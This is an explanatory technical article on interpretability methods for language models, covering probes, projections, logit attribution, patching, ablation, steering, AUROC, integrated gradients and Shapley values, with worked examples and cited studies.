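# Single-number summaries of how a prompt drives a neural network's internal activity

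## What a per-prompt score is and how it is computed

A per-prompt score is a single number that summarises some part of a neural network's internal activity while the network processes one piece of text, the prompt. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, compute these scores mostly for large language models. One score may estimate, from the model's internal state, whether a request is harmful. Another may measure how much one small part of the network pushed the output toward "Paris" and away from "Rome". A model computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers for roughly every word of text, so a single score leaves out nearly all of that information, and what it keeps depends on how the researcher built it.

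### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries in the four base models that Tsatsos studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

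A stack of layers, 32 in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, then refines these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP (also called a feed-forward network). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, it takes a weighted mix of the vectors at that token and earlier ones, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the current token's vector. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes one number from the current vector and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

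The important word in both descriptions is "adds". Heads, MLPs and single neurons are all components in the sense that matters here: they write to a running total, the residual stream, and nothing erases what an earlier component wrote except a later one that writes the opposite. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express the end state at one position as a plain sum:

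final residual stream = token's initial vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In most work on per-prompt scores, this list is the running total that successive layers add to, read partway through the network.

To turn the final total into a prediction, the model first normalises it, which rescales the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, only divides by the root mean square. The model then takes the dot product of the rescaled vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Each dot product is a logit, the raw score of that candidate as the next token, and the softmax function converts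 the logits into probabilities.

Some of the newest models do not use a plain sum. In the standard design, every earlier output enters the total with a weight of 1. Raschka's *Attention Residuals* describes a replacement with learned weights that vary from token to token. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, uses this scheme, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). DeepSeek V4 instead carries four parallel residual streams and mixes them between layers, as described in Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai et al., 2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. One can still take a dot product with any vector inside these newer models, but dividing the result among components is harder because later mixing changes the size of what each component wrote. The formulas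 below are for the standard design.

### Readouts

A readout takes an activation from an ordinary run and converts it to a number without altering the run. The simplest readout is a projection. Choose a direction d of length 1, a fixed vector meant to stand for some concept, and compute

score = h · d

where h is the activation. With h = (2, 1, −1) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0. Had the last coordinate of h been 50, the score would still have been 2.0. Whatever happens at right angles to the direction leaves a projection untouched.

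A direction is usually computed as a difference of means: average the activations over prompts that have the property, subtract the average over prompts that lack it, and rescale the result to length 1. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, wanted to score whether a model's internal state distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They used sixteen pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair resembling "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator activation from the user activation in each pair, and averaged the sixteen differences. A high projection on the result means that a prompt resembles real use, and a low one means that it resembles a test. The choice of sign is arbitrary, since subtracting in the opposite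 order would simply reverse it.

A linear probe gets its direction by fitting instead of subtracting. Its output is

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, usually after some rescaling, and a standard statistical procedure chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score predicts a label. Tsatsos fitted such a probe to separate safe from unsafe requests, using prompts that share their violent vocabulary: one asks how to kill a Python process, its counterpart how to kill a person. The score is the signed distance of x from the probe's boundary, multiplied by the length of w.

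The two recipes can give quite different directions from the same data. A difference of means connects the centres of the two groups and ignores how widely each group scatters around its centre. If harmless prompts already vary a lot along that line, the projection separates the groups badly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a whole family of directions that runs from one recipe to the other:

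w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the matrix of scatter within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ turns the direction away from those with wide scatter, which is roughly what a good probe does. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect, and the result points almost exactly along the plain difference of means.

### Signed attributions

A signed attribution is a number credited to one component, positive if the component pushed a total up and negative if it pushed the total down. Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with any fixed vector splits into one term for each component. When the total is the logit difference between two candidate tokens, the method goes by the name of direct logit attribution:

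credit of component c = c · [g ⊙ (u₁ − u₂)] / r

In this formula, c is what the component wrote at the last position, and u₁ and u₂ are the stored vectors of the two candidate tokens. The vector g holds the learned gains of the final normalisation (⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate), and r is the size that this normalisation divided by on this prompt. A credit of +1.5 means the component raised the first token's logit by 1.5 relative to the second's. The credits of all components and the initial vector add up to the whole logit difference, a property called completeness.

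Logit differences are safer than single logits because softmax depends only on differences. A component that raises every logit by 3 changes no probabilities, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that such a constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. When the model has many possible answers, one answer's logit can be compared with those of a group. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of one confidence level minus the average logit of the nine others.

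In practice, components' credits often have opposite signs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the method to prompts that forbid a particular word, and credits components with shares of that word's logit. When the model avoided the word, MLPs contributed +9.7 and attention −1.2. When the model produced the word, MLPs contributed +12.4 and attention −0.8. MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it in both cases, but the amounts differed, mostly for the MLPs.

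Because this method counts only direct effects, if a head writes something that only a later MLP converts into the answer, the MLP gets the credit and the head may get none. Other methods assign credit to input tokens, for instance by multiplying each token's vector by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change as that vector changes.

The same bookkeeping works for a projection, and it shows how much a projection can conceal. Suppose that just two components, A and B, wrote the activation (2, 1, −1) from the earlier example, on two different prompts:

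| | A writes | B writes | Activation | A's contribution | B's contribution | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | (4, 2, 0) | (−2, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) | +4 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Prompt Q | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 1, −1) | +2 | 0 | 2.0 |

On prompt P, A makes a large contribution along the direction and B cancels half of it. On prompt Q, A contributes the entire score and B writes only at right angles to the direction. The two prompts therefore get the same score through different mechanisms. A better direction would not separate them, because the whole activation is identical, so any probe fitted at this point in the network gives the same output for both. Attributions do distinguish P from Q, but only if the contributions are computed individually and not just summed.

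### Intervention effects

Both families so far describe a run that has already happened. An intervention changes something inside the network, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the outputs:

effect = logit difference in the normal run − logit difference in the altered run

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. In the two-component example, ablating B with zeros raises the projection from 2.0 to 4.0 on prompt P and leaves it at 2.0 on prompt Q. The choice of replacement matters because zeros may put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, as Ferrando and colleagues caution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that papers often leave both this choice and the choice of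 metric implicit.

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The procedure is to run both sentences and save the activations, then run the Colosseum sentence again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference in this context.

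To compare many such patches, researchers usually express each as a fraction. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the common form:

fraction restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All three quantities are logit differences in favour of the clean run's answer, and the corrupted run is the one that receives the patch. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 in the clean run (Eiffel Tower), trails by 2 in the corrupted run (Colosseum), and leads by 2 after the patch. The fraction is then (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Logits work better here than probabilities, which vary less smoothly and flatten out near 0 and 1.

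Ablation tests whether the model's answer depends on a component, while patching tests whether the component can carry the answer, so the two can disagree even in a very small system. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that there are cases where patching any single component flips the model's decision but ablating any single one does not. For example, suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a logit difference of −1. Zeroing either one leaves −0.5, so the decision stays the same. Replacing either one's contribution with a value of +1 from another prompt makes the total +0.5, so the decision flips.

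Steering intervenes on a direction instead of a component. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

h → h + a‖h‖d

and records the change in behaviour. The factor ‖h‖, the length of the activation, keeps a strength of, say, a = 0.1 comparable between models with large and small activations. Steering and readouts can use the same vector, so it is tempting to assume that a direction good for one is good for the other. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses along their family of directions in three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment, and the best probe was never the best direction for steering.

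### Ranking prompts: the AUROC

Researchers most often judge a readout by how well it ranks prompts, and the standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC). For example, suppose three harmful prompts score 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful–harmless pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the score ranks the prompts backwards.

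The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 2 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off above 0.6 would then flag all six prompts instead of three. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that a particular threshold will work well. The choice of pairs also matters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares a model's successful and failed attempts only within the same problem, so that a score cannot earn a higher AUROC just by separating easy problems from hard ones.

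### The choices inside a score

Computing a score such as a projection of 2.0 involves at least half a dozen decisions, and several of them can change the score by more than the effect under study.

The choice of direction affects how well the score performs. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions in the family reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, while the plain difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89 with the same models, layers and texts.

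The choice of layer also matters. In the evaluation-awareness work, all six models had some layer where the AUROC exceeded 0.7, but in the Olmo models it fell below 0.5 at several layers. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the AUROC was near 0.8 in the earliest layers and then dropped to about chance. Trying every layer and reporting the best one on the same data tends to overstate the score's quality. Tsatsos avoided this by choosing the layer on training prompts alone. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45, depending on which prompts were in the training set.

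The score also depends on which token positions are used. A prompt of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer. One can use only the last, as Heidari and colleagues did, average the last eight, as Tsatsos did, or pool all of them by some other rule. For Nemotron, averaging over the tokens recovered a separation in the middle layers that did not appear when using only the last token.

The baseline sets the score's zero point. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) subtracts the average training activation before projecting. In the example above, subtracting a baseline of (1, 1, 0) changes the score from 2.0 to 0.6, and subtracting (3, 1, 0) changes it to −0.6. Changing the baseline shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a statement such as "the score was positive" can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline. Subtracting a baseline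 is useful because activations tend to share a large common part that has little to do with content. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) removes this part because otherwise a search for similar activations returns generic matches.

The unit of a score depends on how the activations are normalised. Sadeghi and Becker found that the variance of a coordinate within one group of prompts averaged about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. By those averages, a projection of 2.0 would be about twenty standard deviations in the Llama model and a small fraction of one in Gemma, so raw scores from different models are not comparable. Tsatsos rescales each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. *Don't Ask* (2026) divides the difference of means by the variance of each coordinate, so that a few very variable coordinates do not dominate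 the direction.

The contrast between the two sets of prompts probably deserves the most suspicion, because it determines what the direction measures, regardless of the direction's name. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" by subtracting trivia questions that the model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it never got right. Depending on the model, it had declined to answer 68 to 92 percent of the questions it never got right. As Sadeghi and Becker observe, the direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will get right, which is not the same as measuring what the model knows. Tsatsos found a similar problem with probes for harmful requests, which flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore partly detect how alarming a prompt sounds.

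### Why researchers want one number, and what to ask of it

A single number can go wrong in many ways, and its appeal is mostly practical. A probe needs a few hundred labelled examples to train and one multiplication per input to run, which Tsatsos says is why it suits outside auditors. Richer methods need far more resources. Balasubramanian and Feizi put the training data for one widely used set of sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many candidate concepts) at around a billion activations. One number per prompt is also easy to plot, average and correlate with other measurements, and it can trigger an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

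How far to trust the score depends on five questions. If it divides a total among components, do the parts add up to that total? Does it beat chance, as measured with a random direction or shuffled labels? Is it similar when the measurement is repeated with other wording or another sample of prompts? Does changing what the score measures or credits change the model's behaviour accordingly? Does it predict new cases that weren't used to build it?

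A score can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others. At the best layer of every model, the evaluation-awareness score of Heidari and colleagues separated test prompts from real ones, and did so better than a random direction. In three of the models they steered, subtracting the direction, which pushes the activations toward the test-like end, raised the average rating of how openly the output mentioned a test. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest rise was about 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger. But across individual prompts, the score's correlation with that rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and random directions did at least as well in four of the six models. The correlation may be weak partly because more than 90% of outputs were rated 0, which left little variation to predict.

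## Theory: when contributions add up and what that proves

Of the five questions, whether the parts add up to the total is the one that algebra can settle in advance. Direct logit attribution is the simplest case. In a model with RMSNorm, it divides up the dot product of the final residual stream x with one fixed vector, w = g ⊙ (u₁ − u₂), which combines the normalisation's gains with the stored vectors of the two candidate tokens. Since x is the sum of the initial vector e, the attention-head outputs aᵢ and the MLP outputs mⱼ, and r is the root mean square of x,

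logit difference = w · x / r = (w · e + Σ w · aᵢ + Σ w · mⱼ) / r

Each term in the bracket, divided by r, is one component's credit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states this as a proposition and proves it in one step, since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The equality is therefore exact on every prompt, whatever the components compute.

LayerNorm needs two small changes. It subtracts the average, which also distributes over the sum, so each component loses its own average. It also adds a learned offset, a constant term that belongs to no component.

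A head's credit can be split further, into one share per token, because its output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses these shares to compare how much a system instruction and a conflicting user instruction contribute to the first token of the reply. The paper leaves out normalisation. Omitting the common divisor r cannot change which of two shares is larger on one prompt, but omitting the gains can, because they weight coordinates differently. The split also holds the attention weights at their values on the prompt, even though the softmax makes every weight depend on all the tokens attended to.

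### The frozen normalisation factor

The logit difference is not a linear function of what the components write, because r is the root mean square of the whole residual stream and every component affects it. The usual workaround is to treat r as a constant, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes for LayerNorm's standard deviation. The total is still correct because the constant is the true value of r on that prompt. However, each credit now describes a hypothetical change in which a component writes something different but r stays the same.

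Two small cases show how much this can matter. Suppose that the stream has two coordinates, that w = (2, 0), and that only components A and B write to the stream.

| | A writes | B writes | r | A's credit | B's credit | Logit difference | Logit difference without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (7, 1) | (0, 6) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Case 2 | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

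In case 1, B gets no credit, yet deleting it shrinks r from 7 to 5 and raises the logit difference by 40 percent. In case 2, B gets half the credit, yet deleting it changes nothing, because the numerator and r both halve. The credits add up to 2 in both cases. In general, if r′ is the normalisation factor once component c is gone,

effect of deleting c = w · c / r + w · (x − c) × (1/r − 1/r′)

The first term is the credit. The second is the rescaling of everything the other components wrote, and direct logit attribution leaves it out.

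*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) measured the problem in a video classifier that also normalises its residual stream before the final dot product. Between 32 and 44 percent of the classifier's readout direction lay along the stream itself. A contribution along the stream only rescales it, as in case 2, so it should get no credit. The gradient of the normalised logit is an alternative, but it is accurate only for small changes, and the changes here are large. The median block (layer) moved the stream by 23.8 percent of its length, and the first block moved it by 97 percent.

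To fix this, they average the gradient over the path along which each block moves the stream. A block's credit then equals the change in the logit when its output is added to the stream. These credits also add up, but they depend on the order in which the blocks write. In case 2, whichever of A and B writes second gets a credit of 0 instead of 1.

Freezing r is usually a mild approximation for comparisons within one prompt. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the factor is about the same for all heads at a given generation step, so it does not affect their ranking, but that it varies between steps. If a component gets a credit of 1.5 on one prompt and 1.2 on another, the difference may therefore come entirely from r, not from what the component wrote.

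### Integrated gradients

Nonlinearity causes the same problem for methods that assign credit to input features, where it occurs throughout the network. The gradient, the natural starting point for these methods, can miss an input that clearly affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

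Their method, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient over the whole journey. Choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a text whose token vectors are all zero. Move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and credit input i with

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

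That the credit equals the whole change in output is no accident. With a single input, substitute t = x′ + α(x − x′), so that dt = (x − x′) dα. The credit becomes

∫ F′(t) dt from x′ to x = F(x) − F(x′)

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. With several inputs, the chain rule gives the rate at which F changes along the path as Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating the left side from α = 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the credits. This is completeness, and the proof works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, straight or not.

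### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy completeness without calculus. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time in some order, and credits each input with the change in output when it is switched. These changes add up to F(x) − F(x′) because the intermediate outputs cancel. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which keeps the sum the same and removes the dependence on any one order. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, computes or estimates these averages.

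Two complete methods can still divide the same total differently. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it credit for the entire change of 1 and gives x₂ none. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the function changes only when the second input switches, and each input goes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

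### One set of credits, three functions

A function of two inputs brings out what the credits leave open. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The function saturates: it rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At (1, 1), the gradient is 0 for both inputs. Resetting either input to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, but resetting both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Along the straight path, both inputs equal α, so the gradient with respect to each is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that. Integrated gradients therefore credits 0.5 to each, and so do Shapley values.

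Each of these numbers correctly measures something different. The gradient shows that slightly increasing or decreasing x₁ would make no difference. Removing one input shows that the output doesn't need that input while the other is present, and removing both shows that it needs at least one of them. The 0.5 is each input's share when the total change of 1 is divided between two inputs with identical roles, but no single removal lowers the output by 0.5.

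Two other functions with the same credits behave quite differently at the same point:

| Function | Gradient for each input | Effect of removing one input | Effect of removing both | Credit to each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first function either input is enough, in the second each contributes independently, and in the third both are necessary. Someone who saw only the credits could not tell which function produced them.

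### Credits depend on the baseline

Completeness fixes the sum of the credits only relative to a baseline, which the researcher chooses. For the saturating function, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the credits at (1, 1) from 0.5 each to 1/6 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. With the baseline at (1, 0), where the output is already 1, both credits are 0. All three sets of credits satisfy completeness.

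*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction, and considers the property too restrictive even with one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) views completeness more favourably, as the property that gives the size and sign of a credit their meaning. The two positions are partly compatible, since a credit of +0.5 has a definite meaning, but only as a share of the difference from a particular baseline.

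Direct logit attribution also has a baseline, though papers rarely describe it that way. It compares each component with one that writes nothing. Suppose a component's output adds 3 to the logit difference on an average prompt and 2 on this one, with the same r. Its credit is +2 relative to writing nothing and −1 relative to its own average. The first number is useful for explaining what made up this logit difference, and the second for explaining what sets this prompt apart from others.

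The baseline for Shapley values can be a whole distribution, in which case one must also choose how to draw replacements for missing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the interventional version, which ignores the remaining inputs when replacing the missing ones, with the conditional version, which uses values that tend to occur alongside the remaining inputs. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, their average is zero, and the model uses only the first. The interventional version gives the second input no credit, while the conditional version gives it half, because observing the second input reveals the first.

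Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version for almost every use because they argue that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that computing interventional values involves testing the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. For questions about mechanism, the first argument seems stronger, but the objection is fair and also applies to patching and ablation.

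### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem illustrated by the three functions in the table above is general. Their theorem applies when the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of models under consideration is moderately rich. Linear means that the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' credits. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, and neural networks easily meet the richness condition.

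Under these conditions, for some questions about how the output responds when an input changes, no rule that uses only the credits is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Guessing "yes" at random with probability p is right in a fraction p of the cases where the answer is yes and 1 − p of the cases where it is no. A rule based on the credits can do no better than this trade-off on the least favourable models in the class.

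Functions of one input show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions x, min(x, 1) and 1 − |1 − x| all equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a credit of 1 in each case. Raising the input from 1 to 2 gives outputs of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, so the credit doesn't determine whether the output rises, stays the same or falls. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, and the richness condition ensures that the class contains functions that can bend this way near the input.

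People do use attributions to answer the questions that the theorem covers. One is whether a small change in an input would noticeably change the output. Another, known as recourse, is whether someone who wants a different decision should raise or lower an input, such as the income on a loan application. A third is whether the model ignores an input entirely for cases close to this one.

Simpler tools can do better on them. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

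The theorem concerns the worst case, so credits may still be useful on a typical trained network, but completeness and linearity alone don't justify trusting them for such questions. Justifying that trust requires knowing more about the model. If the model is linear, for instance, an input's credit is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, so one can recover the coefficient and predict every change exactly.

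### Narrower questions and simpler models

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, accept the theorem, which concerns credits at a single point, but argue that it tests SHAP on a task SHAP was never suited to. A SHAP value gives the height of a feature's contribution at one point, whereas the questions above are about slopes, which a single height can't reveal. They say these questions become easy to answer if one knows the SHAP values across the feature's whole range.

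They think the real limit is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. In the saturating example, either input alone would raise the output by 1, and both together also raise it by only 1, so their interaction is −1. Each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and these scores don't show that the inputs are redundant. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models only if the class contains no interactions.

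One practical way to check whether contributions add up is to train a model that only sums separate functions of each feature, then compare its accuracy with the original's. In predicting tree species from features of the terrain, such a model reached 72.4 percent, against 80.4 for an ordinary neural network. In recognising bird species, a model that summed separate contributions from small patches of the image reached 33.2 percent, against 65.0. A better additive design might narrow the gap, but on the bird task much of the network's accuracy seems to depend on interactions between patches. Language models probably depend on interactions too, since the meaning of one word so often depends on another.

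The most recent response, a November 2026 revision of a paper by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asks how much an explanation narrows down the model behind it. Start with all models in a class that give the observed output on the case in question. Then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on other cases than before. The work concerns tables of data, not text, but its results sort the conditions clearly:

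| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose gradient is bounded and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |

The proof for gradients alters any differentiable function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, giving it any desired gradient there without changing its predictions on a finite set of other cases. Even linear functions with arbitrarily small added wiggles are enough for the result. As noted earlier, the gradient is accurate for small enough changes, but without a limit on how fast it can vary, nobody knows how small those changes must be.

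The results also challenge Enouen and Liu's reply. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP remains uninformative even for models without interactions (sums of one function per feature) if each function can be a tree of any depth. They also extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations. Knowing the SHAP values over a feature's whole range would solve the problem in theory. In practice, only a sample is available, and it helps only if the function is reasonably smooth between the sampled points. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing explanations with information about how robust or stable the model is near the case being explained.

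Direct logit attribution benefits from this kind of restriction. With r held constant, the logit difference is a linear function of what the components wrote, and for linear functions credits are fully informative. If a component had written half as much, and neither r nor any later component had changed in response, the logit difference would have changed by exactly half the credit. The credit is a less reliable predictor of what would happen in the actual network, where r and later components do change.

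### What a matching sum can establish

Completeness is proven, so a sum that doesn't match comes from an error in the calculation, not from the model. The researcher may have forgotten LayerNorm's offset, read an activation at the wrong position or left out a component. With integrated gradients, the usual cause is that software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

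A matching sum rules out such mistakes, but it gives almost no information about whether the credit is divided correctly among the components. Adding 5 to one component's credit and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the total unchanged. With 1,000 components, the sum check is one equation in 1,000 unknowns.

The check also passes no matter how finely the credit is divided. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits each layer's credit among features, which are directions that stand for recognisable concepts. In one example, direct logit attribution gave the final layer a modest +0.7. Features in that layer related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of it. The sum is correct at both levels of detail, but a reader who saw only the layer totals would conclude that little happened in the final layer.

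A matching sum also doesn't show where a contribution originated, because direct logit attribution credits only the last component to write it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that when a later head cancels what an earlier one wrote, the earlier head's credit can have the wrong sign. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later head responds to that output by subtracting 3. Their credits, +1 and −3, sum to −2. If r is unchanged, removing the early head would also remove the later head's response, raising the logit difference by 2. The early head's total effect is therefore −2, although its credit is +1.

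## Sum checks on real prompts

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* proved that the credits must sum to the logit difference, but on a real network, rounding, unusual architectures and coding mistakes can all break this equality. The paper therefore also computed the sum on actual prompts. Each prompt lists several short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labeled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labeled "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence. It didn't learn in training that "bar" marks a complaint, so it has to get the rule from the prompt.

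The paper measures the model's choice by a margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Margins are in nats, so a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. When each label is a single token, the margin equals the difference between their logits, because log-softmax subtracts the same constant from both.

On 144 prompts, the sum of all the credits differed from the model's margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Rounding could explain errors of this size. The models ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits and stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If both labels' logits were in that range, rounding each to the nearest step would change their difference by about 0.04 on average. The average margin on twelve-sentence prompts was 0.68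 nats, so the check would detect the omission of a major component, but not of a head that contributed 0.03.

### What the credits showed

The paper groups Qwen's credits by layer and compares two kinds of prompt. The second kind replaces the sentence to be labelled with one from the other class, so the right answer changes.

| | Share of the margin (nats) | Change under a class flip |
|---|---|---|
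| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

By these figures, the last six layers produce nearly the whole answer, but the paper's interventions suggest that the computation starts in the middle layers. About twenty heads there mark each label token with the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads, mostly in layers 21–29, attend to labels whose class matches and copy them to the final position. "Copier" heads in layers 30–35 then convert this information into logits.

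No single head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads, and a flip of that size needs at least four, since one head can swing from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, the swing involves more heads than this minimum. In Qwen, 14 heads account for half of it and 46 account for 80 percent. In SmolLM3, it takes eight heads to reach half and 45 to reach 80 percent.

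Two dozen "brake" heads push the other way, writing against whichever label appeared most recently. Removing them all raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers. They seem to correct for the reader heads' stronger attention to recent labels, since without them the model tends to pick the most recent label.

The readers' direct credit greatly understates their role. When the researchers copied all attention outputs in layers 21–29 from the flipped prompt into the original run, the margin moved by −1.10 nats, out of what appears to be the same −1.33-nat flip. These layers directly contribute about a quarter of the change but account for more than four-fifths of it in total, because later components convert their outputs into logits.

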